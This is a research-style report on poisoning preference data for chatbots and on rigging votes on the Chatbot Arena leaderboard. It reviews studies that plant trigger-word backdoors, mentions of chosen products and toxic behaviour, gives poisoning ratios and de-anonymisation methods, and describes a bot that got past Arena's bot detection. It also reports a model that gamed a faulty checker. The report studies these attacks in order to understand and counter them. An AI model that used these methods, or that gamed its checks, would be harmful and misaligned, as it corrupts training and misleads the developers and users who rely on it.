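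They added 3,500 pairs to one public dataset, or 1% of its size, and 2,000 pairs to another, or 4.6%. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions became more common over training and reached at least 10% of answers. Across six targets, two sentiments and two datasets, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, at least 95% of the final answers contained the wanted mention. Such an attack would be easy to notice, because the model brought up the target even when it was irrelevant to the question.

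Reinforcement learning amplified this attack instead of resisting it, partly because of the algorithm. In best-of-N training, the language model writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and the language model learns to imitate it. Baumgärtner and colleagues used N = 32 and three rounds. If a fraction p of answers contains the wanted mention, the chance of finding at least one among the 32 is

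1 − (1 − p)³²

For p = 1% this is 28%, and for p = 5.3% it is 82%. If the reward model always picked such an answer, one round could turn a rare mention into a common one. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the attack succeeded whenever the model produced the mention more than 5.3% of the time before reinforcement learning. To help it reach that level, they had also put poisoned answers into the earlier fine-tuning data. The lack of a trigger helped too, because every prompt gave the model a chance to get the reward, whereas Rando and Tramèr's attacker could use only the few prompts containing the secret word.

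In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO, which needs no separate reward model, also loses some of the protection. They used the same Anthropic dataset and the same secret word and swapped answers on three models with about 7 billion parameters. When they chose the pairs at random, they had to poison 4% to 5% of the data, about as much as with PPO.

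The researchers needed to poison far fewer pairs when they chose them carefully. They first trained a clean model, then looked for the pairs in which it most strongly favoured the answer marked as better. Reversing these labels contradicts the model most, so DPO gives them the most weight. After five training passes with 0.5% of pairs poisoned this way, GPT‑4 rated Llama 2's answers 3.42 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Poisoning 4% of pairs at random produced a score of 3.43.

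The 0.5% figure is well known, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a research programme about hidden triggers, repeats it, but it is the most favourable reading of the results. After two passes, the chosen 0.5% scored 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random choice. Measured by a clean reward model's rating, it had less effect than 4% random poisoning even after five passes. The attacker also needs a clean copy of the model to find the right pairs. Llama 2's most influential pairs had almost no overlap with those of the other two models, so a list made for one model may not work on another.

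Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the data when they selected the examples carefully, or 50% when they chose them at random, which they call impractical. The attack needs this much because honest labels on similar prompts counteract the false ones.

Carefully selecting which examples to poison did not help Rando and Tramèr under PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages makes selection less effective. That cannot be a general rule, because RankPoison's selection did help under PPO, though its goal of lengthening answers was much milder.

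The attacker in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), is an ordinary user who supplies no labels, only prompts that the company later uses for reinforcement learning. The attack relies on mistakes the reward model already makes. Chen and colleagues looked for prompts that led a model to write toxic text that an automatic classifier wrongly scored as acceptable. They attached the same trigger, the name of a political figure, to these prompts. During training, the classifier then rewarded the toxic answers.

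They poisoned 40 of 4,000 prompts, or 1%. Based on how many prompts users contributed to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, they estimate that 2 to 10 attackers could supply 1% of a similar dataset. With their stronger method, Llama 2's average toxicity score was 0.25 on prompts with the name and 0.08 on prompts without it, an increase of 227%. With their simpler method, the increase was 26.5%.

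Those percentages look more dramatic than the underlying scores, since 0.25 is still fairly low on a scale that ends at 1. The stronger method also had less effect at the other poisoning ratios than at 1%, which suggests the result is unstable. The reward models were small, publicly available classifiers for hate speech, toxicity or sentiment. A company's own reward model may make fewer such mistakes, or at least different ones that an outsider would struggle to find.

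### Twenty-one models and eight scenarios

These studies used different models, data and aims, so it is hard to tell whether some models are more vulnerable than others. For *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO and used an everyday question, "What do you think?", as the trigger.

In four of the eight scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and poisoned 3% of the data. In the other four, the attacker poisoned 5% to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The poisoned models usually behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent.

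Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen‑1.5‑14B but by less than 1 point in Yi‑1.5‑9B. The effect grew with size among the Qwen‑2.5 models, from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 31 at 7 billion and 78 at 14 billion, but it shrank in Llama 2, from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will be either safer or more exposed. All the models in the comparison were much smaller than leading commercial systems.

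The trigger damaged helpfulness most, lowering its scores by 21 to 58 points, compared with 2 to 20 for truthfulness and at most 12 for honesty. An automatic reward model assigned these scores, so the small changes in honesty may partly reflect limits on what that model can detect.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning ratio r from 0.01% to 5% and measured f, the share of answers that mentioned the subject. They found a log-linear relationship, in which the logarithm of f rises in a straight line with r. For Tesla and Llama‑3‑8B:

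log f = 143.37 · r − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2.

| Poisoning ratio | Share of answers mentioning Tesla, from the formula |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Under the formula, a small amount of poison in this example has almost no effect in absolute terms, and the effect rises steeply between 3% and 5%. Fu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the relationship, that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

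However, the formula is unreliable for forecasting. For Tesla and Qwen‑1.5‑14B, the corresponding line gives 6.5% at a ratio of 3%, but the main experiment measured an increase of 65 points at that ratio. For Trump and Llama‑3‑8B, it gives 189%, which is impossible. The results support the claim that the effect grows faster than the ratio, but they don't establish a threshold below which a developer is safe.

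Fu and colleagues found that a user could sometimes set off the backdoor without the exact trigger. Asking "What are your thoughts?" lowered Llama‑3‑8B's helpfulness by 19 points, compared with 48 for the original trigger question. Other rewordings had much less effect. In another test, they stated the year in each prompt and poisoned only the examples labelled 2024 or 2025. The models also gave worse answers when the prompt said 2026 or 2027, years that never appeared in training. An attacker could use this to plant behaviour that begins after a certain date, when the developer's tests are over.

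### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to build triggers that don't depend on fixed wording. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used angry language in general, combined with violent requests, as the trigger. They collected over 5,000 angry expressions, grouped them by similarity, and poisoned DPO data with a representative of each group. The backdoor carried over to angry wording absent from the training data better than backdoors built on fixed triggers did. An angry user could set off this backdoor without knowing that it exists, whereas a secret trigger word is useful only to people who know it.

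Other recent results are less favourable to attackers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which 10% of the DPO pairs rewarded answers with a negative stance toward AI. After training, the models ranked the attacker's answer higher on nearly all the poisoned pairs. But when they wrote their own answers to new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model, possibly because DPO rewards widening the gap between two answers, which a model can do without making the poisoned answer likely. Hillel and colleagues saw a similar difference between multiple-choice and open questions, so attack results that measure only preferences probably overstate the effect users would see.

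Theory also gives some reason to doubt that a very small amount of poisoned data is always enough. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, by Nika, Nöther and colleagues, analyses how many invented comparisons an attacker needs to force a model into a chosen pattern of behaviour. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites this analysis as showing that the number may be large. It adds that an attacker who can only reverse labels in a fixed dataset has a harder task, because each label is a simple choice between two answers and its effect on the finished model is difficult to predict. These findings are compatible with the successful backdoors, because dictating a model's behaviour in general is a much larger task than changing its answers to prompts that contain one rare word.

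Some developers now train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, so that part of training needs no human raters. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), a small amount of poisoned data can still plant a trigger in the model during this training.

### Which of these powers a chatbot user has

Whether these results apply to a public chatbot depends on what its users can control.

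| Attack | What the attacker controls | Share of data | Result | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts, and choices between two answers | About 5% | Harmful answers after a secret word | Contractor; a user only in part |
| Wang and colleagues | Existing labels across a dataset | 5% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts | Someone who can edit the dataset |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole comparisons, including the answers | 1% or 4.6% | Planted mentions in 18 of 24 cases | Contributor to a dataset |
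| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels of selected pairs | 0.5% | Harmful answers after a secret word | Someone who can edit the dataset and train a clean model |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompts only | 1% | More toxic answers after a common name | Ordinary user |

A chatbot user can put a secret word in a prompt as easily as a contractor can, and some products occasionally ask users to choose between two answers. But users would have trouble finding harmful answers to reward. Rando and Tramèr's annotator compares answers from a model that has not yet had safety training, while a user talks to the finished product, which will refuse most harmful requests in both answers. The coin-flip prompt gets around a similar obstacle for false statements that look harmless. A user could combine it with a trigger, but none of these experiments tested that.

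Users can't reverse other people's labels, search the training data for the most influential pairs, or write the chatbot's answers for it. RankPoison, Best-of-Venom and the DPO attack each need at least one of these powers. But companies that train on public datasets may give outsiders some of these powers. One of the datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned took its preferences from Reddit votes, so anyone who posted and voted there had a small influence on it. The researchers added finished pairs to the dataset and did not test whether coordinated voting could have produced them.

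Contractors remain the best placed to plant a secret trigger word because their job includes writing harmful requests, so a developer can't find a saboteur by searching for such requests. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another choose between the answers, which Anthropic had not done for the dataset they used. A developer can split the work this way among paid annotators, but a chatbot user who rates an answer has nearly always written the prompt too.

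## Rewarding random output: when noise is harmless and when it is not

The attackers in the experiments so far all had a specific goal, such as planting a false fact or a hidden trigger. Someone who only wants to damage a chatbot might expect random behaviour to be enough. Random behaviour can mean three different acts, which affect training in very different ways.

A person who clicks at random, regardless of the answer, adds label noise. The clicks have no common direction, so they mostly cancel, and their main effect is to make the model's estimate of what people like less certain. A person can also give a thumbs-up to random text whenever it appears. Those ratings all push in the same direction, but the model almost never writes such text, so there is hardly anything to rate. In the coin-flip attack of Hillel and colleagues, only the model's choice between two sentences is random. The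 attacker rewards the same false sentence every time, so the effects of the ratings add up.

### Coin flips and coordinated votes

Suppose users compare answers A and B to the same question, and honest users prefer A 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that fits these votes is log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. If 20% of the votes are coin flips, A's share becomes

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74

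and the gap falls to 1.05. If the same 20% always choose B, A's share is 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 and the gap is 0.58.

If a share q of voters flip coins, A gets 0.5 + 0.3(1 − q) of the votes, which stays above one half until everyone is flipping coins. If they always choose B instead, A gets 0.8(1 − q), which drops below one half when q passes 37.5%. The last column of the table applies the formula for the ideal tuned model, with β = 0.5, to a model that gave the two answers equally often before tuning.

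| Votes | A's share | Reward gap | How often the tuned model gives A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 20% coin flips | 74% | 1.05 | 89% |
| 20% always B | 64% | 0.58 | 76% |
| 50% coin flips | 65% | 0.62 | 78% |
| 50% always B | 40% | −0.41 | 31% |

It would take about 53% coin flips to do as much damage as 20% coordinated votes.

The same difference appears in each training step. Let m be the gap the model has learned so far. A vote for A raises m in proportion to 1 − σ(m), and a vote for B lowers it in proportion to σ(m), so a random vote changes m on average in proportion to ½ − σ(m). This is zero when m = 0, where the model has no preference, and −0.3 when m = 1.39. Random votes therefore pull m back to zero but no further. A voter who always picks B changes m in proportion to −σ(m), which is still −0.5 at m = 0, so these votes keep lowering m until honest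 votes balance them.

Under KTO, random thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs on the same answer cancel on average if the developer weights them equally, because their gradients then have equal size and opposite sign. If the developer doubles λ_D, the weight on thumbs-ups, to make up for their scarcity, random clicks mildly reinforce whatever the model said.

Random votes also make the result less certain. If 20% of votes are coin flips, a developer needs about 1.9 times as many votes to be equally sure that A is better. If only eleven people vote, the coin flips raise the chance that most pick B from 1.2% to 4.1%.

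### Prompts that few honest users rate

The 37.5% threshold applies to the votes on one comparison, not to all the ratings a company collects. Among n honest votes, A leads B by 0.6n, so an attacker needs slightly more than 0.6n votes to reverse the order. The attacker would need 601 votes against 1,000 honest ones, but only 7 against 10. On a service that collects ten million ratings, those 7 votes are less than one in a million.

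People rarely type exactly the same prompt, so the honest votes that count are those on similar questions. An obscure topic may have no such votes, and prompts that contain a secret trigger word never have any.

A random voter can also decide a question that has only one rating. But that person is as likely to favour the right answer as the wrong one, and over many obscure questions the errors point in different directions. The attacker's advantage comes from choosing the question. (The same arithmetic applies to leaderboards that rank models by public vote.)

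### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much noise preference tuning can tolerate. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of document summaries and of chatbot replies. A much larger reward model picked the better answer in each pair, and its choices were treated as correct. Gao and colleagues then made between 5% and 50% of these labels wrong, trained the small model on them with DPO, and used the reward model to compare its new answers with those of the untuned model.

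The noise rate here is the share of labels that are wrong. A coin flip is right half the time, so having 20% of voters flip a coin corresponds to a noise rate of only 10%.

Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the tuned model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still improved the model at 45% noise, the rate that would result if 90% of voters chose at random. At 50%, the labels contained no information and tuning made the model slightly worse.

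Simple arithmetic suggests why the decline speeds up. At a noise rate of η, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by a margin of 1 − 2η, as a fraction of all labels. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% shrinks that margin by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 40% to 50% eliminates the margin.

Real preference data is already noisy. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one benchmark disagreed with the reference judgements. If 35% of labels are already wrong, replacing a fifth of the voters with people who choose at random raises the noise rate to 38%. Replacing them with people who always choose the worse answer raises it to 48%, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Sincere disagreement therefore does little harm on its own, but it means fewer coordinated attackers are needed to make the data useless.

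Gao and colleagues also tried a larger β, but this did not protect the model from wrong labels and sometimes made the results worse. One likely reason is that the model itself had written both answers in every pair, so it could learn to prefer the worse one without moving far from its starting point.

These results come from one small model and one training method, and the same judge supplied the labels and scored the outcome. Later studies of DPO had similar results. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the labels at random cut plain DPO's win rate on a standard benchmark by 8.7%. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tested flip rates of 30% and 60% and found that every method, including variants designed to withstand noise, performed worse as noise rose.

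*SAFER* (2025) compared flipping a reward model's training labels at random with flipping chosen ones. Randomly flipping between 0.5% and 5% of the labels left a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety questions between 91.9% and 93.2%. The study then used safety-related features found inside the reward model to choose which labels to flip. This damaged the model's safety judgements, while its judgements of ordinary chat stayed close to normal at some of the poisoning levels.

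### How random real users' errors are

Gao and colleagues flipped labels by a fixed rule, independently for each pair, but real users share habits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained models to predict users' thumbs-ups. Users often skipped the button when the bot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers above clarifying questions. They also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor learned to score flattery highly.

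In a small study, these predictions agreed well with the developers' main reward model, but the developers judged them unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers. More users would not have solved the problem, because errors in the same direction do not average out. Such errors skew the result in the same way as voters who always choose B, even if nobody coordinates the users.

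Users also give feedback in words, and researchers disagree about how useful it is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted this feedback from follow-up messages in two public chat collections. Using its content improved a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation is mostly at fault. They asked models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it in 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

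A language model first screened the feedback and kept only the 47.9% of complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint reflects a personal preference rather than a fault in the recipe, and training on it might teach the model to give everyone vegan pasta recipes.

The improvement is less certain than the percentages suggest. On the real conversations, human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a problem was fixed (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test also measured whether the revision addressed the complaint, and addressing a complaint is easier for a model that has read it. The models used the feedback only to revise a single answer, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company trains a model on thousands of such complaints.

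### Random and exploitable errors in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code offers a cleaner comparison, because a program scores the answers and researchers can control its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. If its errors depend on nothing else, a right answer earns on average

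(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

more than a wrong one. While this number is positive, training should still move in the right direction, only more slowly.

Models differ in how much of this noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5‑7B's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama‑3.1‑8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

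In 2025, researchers reported that Qwen's mathematics models improved on a well-known test after training on completely random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes such gains to memorised answers and adds that meaningless rewards typically make a model worse at language overall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other model families did not improve nearly as much, and that some researchers attribute the gains to the training algorithm and the way they were measured. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of the same model received identical answers and identical random rewards, yet one gained more than the other. A developer can't assume that random feedback will leave a model unchanged, but nobody has found a way for an attacker to steer a model with it.

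Consistent errors did far more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested deliberately faulty checkers on arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with a correct checker solved 85.6% of problems at the first attempt. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the score fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem. When the checker also accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", the score stopped rising at 64.3%. The size of the drop depended on how much extra reward the trick earned and how often the model already used it before training. Models rarely produce gibberish before such training, so they are less likely to learn it as a trick.

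### Why gibberish is hard to reward

A chatbot rarely writes nonsense unless asked, and even an attacker who asks for it has trouble getting many ratings to reinforce the same output. In the coin-flip attack, two hundred thumbs-ups can all go to one sentence, but random strings practically never repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. The model would have to learn a general tendency to produce random text from examples that share no words or meaning.

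The KL penalty also works against it. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers often charge the penalty token by token:

β · (log π(token) − log π_ref(token))

The penalty that deters gibberish is a weak defence against a plausible lie. Suppose a model has learned to pick tokens uniformly from the 50,000, and its frozen copy would have given a typical one of them a probability of one in 100 million. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.76 per token, or 76 points of reward for a 100-token answer. If a model has instead learned always to give a fluent false sentence that its frozen copy would have written once in a million answers, the penalty for the whole sentence is β · log(1,000,000), or about 1.4 points.

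A reward model may give gibberish a high score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model to search for meaningless text that reward models scored highly. One leading reward model gave this text average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 in two versions of the attack, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT‑5. Ordinary users could not lead a chatbot to such text by upvoting its answers, because the search needed thousands of scored attempts outside normal language. But the result suggests that the KL penalty helps keep training away from such text.

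OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was rewarded for the outputs people liked least. OpenAI wrote that reversing the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, but because the penalty was reversed too, the model kept writing natural language. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

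As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested directly whether users can make a chatbot incoherent by giving gibberish a thumbs-up. If the model is retrained often, attackers might be able to do this gradually, by a route like the one Williams and colleagues found, starting with answers that contain a garbled word or two. But almost all honest users dislike garbled text, whatever the topic, so their ratings would oppose the attacker's on all but the most obscure prompts.

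### Gibberish from 250 documents, without any ratings

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment that made models produce gibberish by inserting documents into their pretraining data. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The experiment involved no ratings, so it is not evidence about their effects. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

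Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

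The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but poisoning them took no more documents. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. This fits the arithmetic for rarely rated prompts, because no clean document contained the trigger, so none offset the poisoned ones.

Pretraining also lacks both of the obstacles that protect a chatbot from learning gibberish. The model learns to imitate every token of a document, including tokens it would never have written, and it is not penalised for drifting from a frozen copy of itself. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished chatbots to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But in those experiments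 too, the attacker wrote the answers and the model imitated them.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns such a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this effect. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes it as a test of simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

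Hillel and colleagues cite the study to support their view that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share. But Rando and Tramèr got a contrary result with a reward model, so the figure of 250 documents can't be converted into a number of thumbs-up ratings.

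## Chatbot Arena: rigged votes on a public rating platform

Chatbot Arena is a website where the public compares chatbots. It opened in May 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. The site uses the public's votes to rank the models and has published its method, so the effect of a vote is easier to work out than the effect of most attacks on training, which pass through steps that outsiders can't see.

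A visitor types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer side by side without their names. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes, scoring each chatbot rather than each response. On Arena's scale, borrowed from chess ratings, a model that leads another by 400 points should win ten times for every loss.

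The text ranking covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes on 21 August 2026, according to the Iranian news report *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* from Mehr News. The leading models have similar scores, so a small change in score can move a model several places. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese outlet ITHome, reproduces the table for 12 to 18 October, in which the first model had 1,525 points and the tenth had 1,494. With that 31-point lead, the first would beat the tenth only 54% of the time.

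### Where the votes go

A rigged ranking changes a model only if developers train on the votes or use the scores to choose between models.

Arena has shared its data with developers for years. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, promised to publish 20% of the votes from time to time, with the prompts, the answers and the models' names. It also offered companies that wanted to improve their models early access to the conversations in which those models had answered. A later version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, promised to publish every vote behind the ranking from 1 July 2025, but only some of the prompts and answers. The votes and model names are enough to recalculate the ranking, but preference tuning also needs the prompts and answers. By September 2025, LMArena was describing its public releases as "a fraction of the data".

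Under its April 2026 policy, Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models "to help them improve their models". The policy doesn't specify whether developers train on the votes, and they could use the conversations only to look for faults. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) notes that researchers have used open preference data of this kind to train and evaluate reward models.

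In an experiment by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT, training a model on more Arena data improved its performance in the arena, though it did slightly worse on outside tests, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. The researchers also found that OpenAI's and Google's models accounted for 61.4% of all the data collected. LMArena disputed the study's criticisms. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) reports that LMArena's organisers argued that access to the data is good because it helps companies serve the preferences of millions of people.

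For example, in April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released. Nobody rigged any votes, but the platform said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". The platform published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and tightened its rules. According to The Decoder, the ordinary version ranked much lower.

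### Recognising a model and voting for it

The models' anonymity is the main obstacle for someone who wants to promote one of them. But chatbots' answers differ in vocabulary, formatting and length, and software trained on enough of them can often identify which model wrote an answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models and, with suitable prompts, identified most of them with over 95% accuracy. Members of the Arena team helped write the paper.

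Huang and colleagues then used a record of 1.67 million past votes to simulate an attacker. The attacker requested comparisons, called battles, and voted only when it recognised the target model. The table lists battles and votes separately.

| Change in rank | Votes | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
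| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Models near the bottom were easier to move, partly because they had fewer votes. Huang and colleagues write that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their results, raising the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 votes and pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125.

The number of battles measures effort better than the number of votes, since the target appeared in only about one battle in 65. The vote counts also seem to leave out mistakes. The simulation assumed that the software wrongly reported the target in 5% of the other battles. At that rate, an attacker who requested 206,000 battles would cast about 10,000 votes for the wrong models. These votes would be spread across many models and mostly cancel out, but they would make the attacker easier to notice.

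Zhao and colleagues used 55,000 past votes on 64 models to test the effects of careless and hostile voters. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, one of three test models rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. When 10% of the votes came from attackers favouring a chosen model, Llama‑2‑7B rose from 21st to 17th and Mistral‑7B from 36th to 29th. With 1% hostile votes, Llama‑2‑7B fell two places even though the attackers favoured it, so small differences in this test are probably due to chance.

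### Votes in battles without the target

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears misses nearly all battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed how to use the other battles too, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. A model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores, so a vote against a rival can help the target even when the target isn't in the battle.

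One of their methods estimates the effect of a vote with the older chess formula, in which a model's score changes by

μ · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the chance of winning, and μ sets the step size. Suppose a rival with 1,500 points meets a weak model with 1,300. The rival should win 76% of the time. An honest win raises its score by 0.24μ, but a false vote for the weak model lowers it by 0.76μ. A few such votes can put the target ahead if it is just behind the rival.

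Min and colleagues simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes, adding 20,000 rigged ones in their main tests. They compared the best attack that rigs only battles involving the target model with the best one that rigs any battle.

| Conditions | Places gained by waiting for the target | Places gained by using every battle |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows every model's name | About 4 | About 10 |
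| Attacker can't identify the models in half the battles | 3 | 6 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 6 |
| Honest users add 100,000 votes | 4 | 10 |

A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and software that had to identify the models. There, the two methods that used every battle moved models up by an average of five and three places, respectively.

The paper's abstract claims that "hundreds" of votes are enough to improve a model's rank, and later work repeats this. That may be true where several models have nearly equal scores, but 20,000 is a more accurate figure for the main experiments. Min and colleagues also use "vote" for what Huang and colleagues call an "interaction", so comparing 20,000 with 3,127 would make the newer attack look worse than it is.

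*InterPol* (2026) supports the basic finding with a more recent model, OpenAI's o3. Moving o3 from fifth to first took 45,800 interactions when the attacker voted only for o3, and 22,200 when the attacker also voted against higher-ranked models.

Some rankings are so close that even a small attack could change the leader. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that deleting two of 57,477 votes in one set of Arena data moved first place from one version of GPT‑4 to another. In both votes, the original leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and surprising results like these move a score most. The researchers found the two votes by searching the finished data for those that mattered most, and an ordinary user can't delete other people's votes, so the result doesn't demonstrate an attack.

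### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed in *Leaderboard Hacking* that an attacker can change a model's ranking with only honest votes. The attacker asks questions that suit the target model, such as ones in a language it handles well, then votes for whichever answer is better.

Suppose a model has won 45% of 1,000 battles but wins 75% of those in Hungarian. If an attacker adds 100 honest votes on Hungarian prompts, the model's overall win rate rises to 47.7%. Against average opponents, this adds about 19 points to its rating, more than half the gap between first and tenth place in October 2026.

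Fleisig and colleagues simulated this on just over 100,000 past votes. With up to 10,000 added votes, some models rose 15 places, including Reka Core, which went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts. As few as 500 prompts changed some models' ranks. The results probably overstate what an attacker could do, because the researchers added copies of past battles and included any language with at least 20 battles. If a model had been lucky in 20 Hungarian battles, every copy would repeat those results, but in a real attack the model would have to win new battles.

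Developers can also influence a ranking by entering more models. Adding ten copies of a model that loses to the target but usually beats the target's rivals raised some targets by up to 15 places. Combining this with chosen prompts raised one target by 45 places. Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the way Bradley-Terry rewards a high average win rate, which depends on which questions people ask and which opponents are present, even if each vote is sincere.

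In training, too, someone who asks a chatbot hundreds of questions on one subject and rates every answer honestly increases that subject's share of the preference data, and a filter for dishonest ratings won't correct this.

### What happened on the live site

Huang, Min, Fleisig and their colleagues changed rankings only in simulations that used past votes. Min and colleagues also collected answers from three models on the real site to check that their software could recognise them, but they cast no votes there.

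On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to Chatbot Arena, read the answers and submit votes. The program got past the site's bot detection, and it always voted for a tie to avoid distorting the data. The test shows that a program could submit votes, but not whether Arena later discarded them or whether thousands more would have gone unnoticed.

A fifth of the answers in the test came from the Yi‑Lightning models, which their developer released two days later. Arena apparently showed new models far more often than others, so a developer who knew the launch date could collect votes for its own model much faster.

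In January 2025, the Arena team stated in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only weak evidence that none had occurred, because the most careful simulated attackers were the hardest to detect.

### The cost of getting past the safeguards

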